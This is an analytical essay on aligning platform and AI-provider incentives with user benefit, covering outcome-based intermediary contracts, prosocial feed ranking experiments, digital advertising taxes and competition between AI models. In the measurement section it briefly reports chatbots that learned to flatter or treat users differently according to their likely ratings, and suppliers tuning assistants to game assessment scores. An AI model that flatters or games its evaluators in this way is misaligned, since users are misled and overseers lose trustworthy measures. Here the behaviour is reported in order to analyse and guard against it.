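Current laws restrict some designs and make some records accessible, but platforms still earn their money from attention. Some researchers want to change that through institutional alignment, which means revising payments, metrics, rules and oversight so that organisations deploying AI benefit from serving people well.

A scheme to change what the market rewards needs a better measure of benefit than watch time, and someone with a reason to pay for that benefit. The measure has to stay accurate when companies and creators try to inflate it, and outsiders have to be able to check the results. Advertisers fund YouTube's payments for Shorts, which have some protection against bots. But the payments reward engaged views, and outsiders can't see the records.

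| Proposal | Measure of benefit | Who pays | Protection against gaming | Outside check | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market intermediaries | Interviews about users' own goals | Users, as a group | Independent assessor | Audits | Contracts untested as of August 2025 |
| Ranking by considered judgement or cross-group agreement | Surveys, or predictions of approval | Advertisers, if users stay | Little tested | Trials by outside researchers | Yes, in field experiments |
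| Advertising taxes | None | – | – | Tax audits | Yes, mainly to raise revenue |
| Competition between AI providers | Users' own comparisons | Users or advertisers | Rivals who gain by correcting a bias | Users' own tests | Theory and simulations |

### What people choose and what they value

Companies mostly infer people's preferences from their behavior. Economists call these revealed preferences. Someone who keeps scrolling, for example, is assumed to prefer scrolling to stopping. Edelman and colleagues object that the same choice can come from a value, an impulse, social pressure or an addiction, and behavior alone doesn't show which. A person who puts career ahead of relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to other people's expectations.

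Some economists deal with this by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that the choices themselves can't show which conditions to exclude, so somebody has to make that judgement, and they would rather make it openly. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also depends on a judgement of this kind. It can separate compulsive from deliberate viewing only because its designers decided that the deliberate self's aims are the ones that count.

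Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record why people care about something as well as what they pick. In one existing method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in a good response. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might end up wanting the girl to be able to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge which values are wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

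That is good evidence that people will accept the procedure, but not that they would be better off if a company followed the results. The interviewer could also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI, it becomes hard to distinguish what users want from what they merely went along with. They also say that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

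### An intermediary that pays for benefit

A better measure changes little unless somebody pays according to it. AI companies currently charge by the token (a fragment of text) or by subscription. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging by the token can reward wordiness, and that subscriptions can reward cutting quality to save costs. Individual customers can't negotiate better terms, because no large company will write a special contract for someone who pays $20.

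The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (2025) proposes an AI agent that negotiates for many users at once. The agent would ask users what they hope to gain, group those with similar needs, invite bids from suppliers, and pay suppliers according to how well users say their lives went. Similar contracts exist where results are easy to measure. Airlines pay for engine maintenance by the flight hour, and some insurers pay health providers according to patients' health. The institute argues that AI could make less tangible benefits cheap enough to assess.

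Suppose an intermediary represents 10,000 people who want an AI assistant to help them keep up friendships and finish personal projects. Each month it interviews a random 400 of them and scores how much the assistant helped each one, from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as they hoped for). For each of the 10,000 users, the assistant's supplier receives $6 plus $8 times the average score. At an average of 0.5, it earns $10 per user, or $100,000 in total. If each user costs $9 to serve, its profit is $10,000.

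This is close to a linear contract, which pays a fixed fraction of the profit and is perhaps the simplest way to pay for performance, according to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026). A more confident supplier might bid $2 plus $16 times the score. It would also earn $10 at a score of 0.5, but $11.60 instead of $10.80 at 0.6. The institute expects bids like this to help show which suppliers are confident in their product.

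Measurement could fail at several points:

- **Flattery.** An honest improvement that raises the score by 0.05 earns the supplier $4,000 a month. If making the assistant more flattering raises the score by 0.10, that earns $8,000, even if users end up worse off.
- **Unprofitable users.** A user who scores 0.2 brings in $7.60 and costs $9. If 2,000 users score that low, the supplier gains $2,800 a month by driving them away. The intermediary could prevent this by continuing to count people who leave.
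- **Improvement that would have happened anyway.** People may sign up when they are lonely and then recover without help. Suppose users' average score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, while the same measure of how their lives are going rises from 0.40 to 0.47 among people on a waiting list. The assistant contributed only 0.03, worth $2,400 at the contract's rate, but the supplier collects $40,000 on top of the $6 minimum.
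- **Harm that appears later.** A monthly interview would miss a dependence that takes a year to develop. Paying after a year would help, but the supplier would have to wait for its money. The institute's design therefore includes financing for suppliers.

Comparing users with a waiting list is the best protection against overpaying, but it is expensive. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the intermediary would need to interview about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. At $5 an interview, that would cost about $15,700, or 16% of a month's payments. The institute acknowledges that assessment must be cheap relative to what it protects, or suppliers go back to working on whatever is easy to measure.

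Users would also have to trust the intermediary. The institute wants intermediaries to be audited nonprofits that compete with each other and use transparent assessments. But a supplier that knows the interview questions can train its assistant to answer them well, and Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to treat users differently according to how each user was likely to rate a conversation. An intermediary would therefore need to keep some of its tests secret from everyone but the auditors.

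Money may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In August 2026, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in less than $1 a year per weekly user, so a group of users could match advertisers' spending with very little money, although covering the cost of the service would take much more. Content platforms have a harder problem in working out how much each piece of content helped. People can tell whether a month with an assistant helped them, but not how much each of 200 clips contributed to a pleasant evening. It would be easier for an intermediary to pay a whole platform according to how much it benefits users, and let the platform decide how to reward creators.

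The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to test its approach in summer 2025 by matching 200 people with social events. That August, according to its *Looking for testers for a Social App*, it was still recruiting people to try an app that suggests activities for friends, and it intended to add contracts later. Businesses have made more progress in paying AI suppliers by results. *Teaming Up with AI* cites Amazon's 2026 guidance, which encourages companies to pay for AI services according to measurable results. It also warns that if a few suppliers dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power will get such terms, which is an argument for consumers to bargain together.

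### Ranking by judgement or agreement

Platforms could keep their advertising and change only how they rank content. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted to see. Nobody used this feed, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to it.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested changed feeds on people who were actually using them. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension altered what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The sample of 9,386 Americans was randomly divided between the platforms' normal feeds and five alternatives:

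- moving up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- doing the same while moving down insults and moral outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable
- adding news from credible sources with varied politics

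Across all five, the gap between how warmly participants felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That equals about two and a half years of the recent rise in American polarisation. The change is small, and the study had ten main outcomes, so one result that just reaches significance could be due to chance. However, a similar ten-day experiment on X already found a reduction of 2.1 points.

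The effects on engagement were also small. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms don't have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business.

The changed feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, and participants rated their recent experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The added news and the challenges to stereotypes accounted for most of that decline. Moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down has the best overall record, because it reduced polarisation without a significant drop in these ratings. The feed based on agreement between Republicans and Democrats did less well, because its effect on polarisation wasn't statistically significant and it reduced time spent on X.

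The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effects. It also couldn't change what creators made. Stray and colleagues expect creators to produce more constructive posts if platforms reward such posts, and think this could matter more than the direct effect on users.

Creators could also try to game the new ranking. Suppose a platform ranks posts with software whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with readers' considered judgements. A creator who publishes the highest-scoring of 50 drafts then raises readers' judgement of the post by about 1.1 standard deviations, half the gain in the software's score. Readers still benefit, so an imperfect measure can be worth using. But the correlation might weaken if creators learn to write posts that the software rates as compassionate but readers find empty.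 The platform would have to keep checking the scores against new reader surveys.

The researchers tested the rankings without needing the platforms to change their systems. This is the strength of the approach, because others could use browser extensions to check a company's claims about its feed, at least on desktop.

### Taxes on digital advertising

A tax on advertising would make attention less profitable without requiring anyone to measure how much content benefits people. Austria introduced a 5% tax on large companies' online advertising revenue in 2020, and Maryland passed one of up to 10% in 2021. Both tax an advertisement beside a chemistry lesson at the same rate as one beside a fake news report, so they reduce the profit from holding attention without rewarding more beneficial content.

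The best case for a high tax on advertising revenue is that it could push platforms towards other business models. If a service could earn $30 a year per user from advertising or $25 from subscriptions, a tax above about 17% would make subscriptions more profitable. Viewers would then pay for the service directly, but some couldn't afford to, and people also pay for services they use compulsively.

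A tax might make recommendations worse if platforms kept their advertising, because in Chen and colleagues' model, higher advertising returns reduce unwanted recommendations. This is an inference, since they don't analyse taxes.

The tax's effect depends on its rate and on whether it applies to revenue or profit. In the earlier example, a thousand unwanted views were worth $3 to a creator and $4 to advertisers, so the platform sold the attention to advertisers, paid the creator $3 in cash and kept $1. A 10% tax on advertising revenue would leave the platform with $3.60, which is still enough to pay the creator and make a profit. A 30% tax would leave it with only $2.80, so it would do better to give the creator the unwanted views instead of cash. The switch comes at 25%, well above the Austrian and Maryland rates. A tax on profit after payments to creators wouldn't cause the switch at any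 rate below 100%, because the platform would always keep part of the $1.

The inference is also weak evidence about whether viewers would be worse off, since even the platform that is best for viewers in the model makes unwanted recommendations to motivate creators. The model also assumes that the platform will keep relying on advertising, which a high tax might change.

Edelman and colleagues suggest a higher tax rate only for harmful activity, such as addictive products. That would target the problem more precisely, but a government would have to decide which products count as harmful. In the United States, a tax based on the content of videos could face the same free-speech challenge as a ban on paying for slop.

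### Can competition do the work?

The market may not need to be redesigned, because rival AI companies have different biases and users can use the competition between them to their advantage. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that users can benefit in this way even when no company's model is well aligned.

In one example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose drug A would cure 60% of a certain group of patients and drug B would cure 70%. If only A's maker supplied a model, it would gain by steering the doctor to A. But B's maker, once it has a model too, gains by telling the doctor the truth about B. For other patients, A will be the better drug, and A's maker will have the reason to be honest. One company's extra sales are the other's loss,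 so averaging the two companies' aims cancels their biases and leaves only the aim of curing the patient.

The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' aims comes close to the user's own. If *u* is the user's benefit from an outcome, *U*ᵢ is company *i*'s benefit from it, the weights *w*ᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and *c* is a constant, then for every possible outcome

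|Σ*w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*.

Benefits range from 0 to 1, and *ε* is the largest remaining error. The user doesn't need to know the weights. The companies must also commit to how their models will behave, and the user must know enough about that behaviour to respond well.

Collina and colleagues prove three results under this condition:

- A user who consults every model does almost as well as with one perfectly aligned model, losing at most 2*ε*, provided that such a model could have led them to the best decision.
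- A less strategic user, who reports their beliefs honestly and sometimes makes mistakes, also does nearly as well as possible if their own information overlaps enough with the models'.
- A user who evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one loses at most 2*ε*, with no further assumptions about the information.

The proofs all use the fact that any company could switch to the behaviour that is best for the user. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching. The weighted average of the companies' gains from switching is roughly the user's gain, so the user can't have much left to gain either.

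To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt, then found the weighted mixture of ratings closest to a target set. Its error was about 52% lower than that of the best single version, and with film ratings the reduction was more than 70%. A simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version, so the benefit depends on which weights are available. Most differences between reworded prompts are also accidental, and commercial biases may not cancel in the same way.

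Attention markets meet these conditions poorly. If every company gains when people stay longer, all their aims are biased toward longer sessions, and no weighted average can remove that bias. Suppose the least biased company values the longest possible session at 0.2 more than the shortest, beyond any benefit to the user. Even with the best constant, *ε* is then 0.1, so users could lose up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding ten more companies with the same incentive wouldn't improve the guarantee.

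A company with the opposite incentive would help offset the bias toward long conversations. A chatbot sold at a flat monthly fee, for example, costs more to run when conversations are longer. If its owner loses 0.1 from the longest sessions while an ad-funded rival gains 0.2, giving the subscription company two-thirds of the weight cancels the bias exactly. On this reasoning, a variety of business models protects users better than a large number of similar companies.

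The other conditions are harder to meet. Users have to choose the service that benefits them most, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model they may keep watching on impulse. Companies have to commit to how their models behave, but feeds adapt constantly and a chatbot's personality can change with an update. The theory also assumes that a company cares what happens to users even if they choose a rival, but a platform earns nothing from someone who has left. The theory therefore fits shopping or medical advice, where sponsors compete to sell different products, much better than it fits a video feed.

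### Who decides what counts as benefit

In Stray and colleagues' experiment, adding news reduced polarisation, as the researchers wanted, but participants rated their experiences slightly worse. Whether a ranking counts as an improvement can therefore depend on the measure used. A platform that adopted this ranking would be putting a social goal ahead of its users' own ratings. That may be justified, since polarisation also affects people who don't use the platform, but the platform couldn't defend the choice by claiming that it gives users what they want.

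Considered judgements seem less paternalistic because they come from users themselves. But the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences also showed people less content from the other political side, which some would call a harm and others a reasonable choice.

Edelman and colleagues say they don't want to impose any single idea of a good life, but their approach still has to decide what counts as a value. They suggest one way to do this is to leave out aims that are merely a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. But a user struggling to pay the rent might reasonably want an assistant to put money first. Users who enjoy AI slop could similarly object if an assessor treated their enjoyment as a passing impulse.

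An intermediary could reduce this danger by letting users state their own goals, change them at any time and leave for a competitor. Users can't opt out of a government tax or a ranking rule in the same way, so either one needs stronger evidence of harm and a way for people to challenge the decision.

### Why it is hard to go first

If only one platform changes its ranking, it could lose users before it benefits. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, users gain from ranking by quality mainly because creators respond by making better content. But creators often post the same video on several platforms, so they may not respond to a change on only one.

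Suppose a misleading headline raises a video's views by 20% on ordinary platforms and halves them on a platform that penalises such headlines. If the penalising platform has 15% of the creator's audience, the headline still raises total views by 9.5%, so the creator keeps it. That platform then has to choose from the same videos as its competitors. If platforms with 60% of the audience adopted the penalty, the headline would cut total views by 22%. The headline starts to reduce total views when the penalty covers about 29% of the audience, so a few large platforms could change what creators make without the rest joining in.

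Reducing payments alone carries a similar risk. The creators most likely to leave are those who can easily earn more elsewhere, and they may include the ones viewers value most. A platform could limit the loss by moving money from low-rated to high-rated videos instead of cutting the total, but it would need a measure of benefit that creators trusted.

Companies could agree to change together, although competition law might limit such agreements. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that voluntary pledges work only when few enough companies are involved to meet and agree, and that regulation concentrates power in governments and in the large firms that can afford to comply. But regulation means that no company has to change before the others. The EU's Digital Services Act already applies the same duties to every platform above its size threshold, and those platforms together probably have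 far more than 29% of most creators' European audience.
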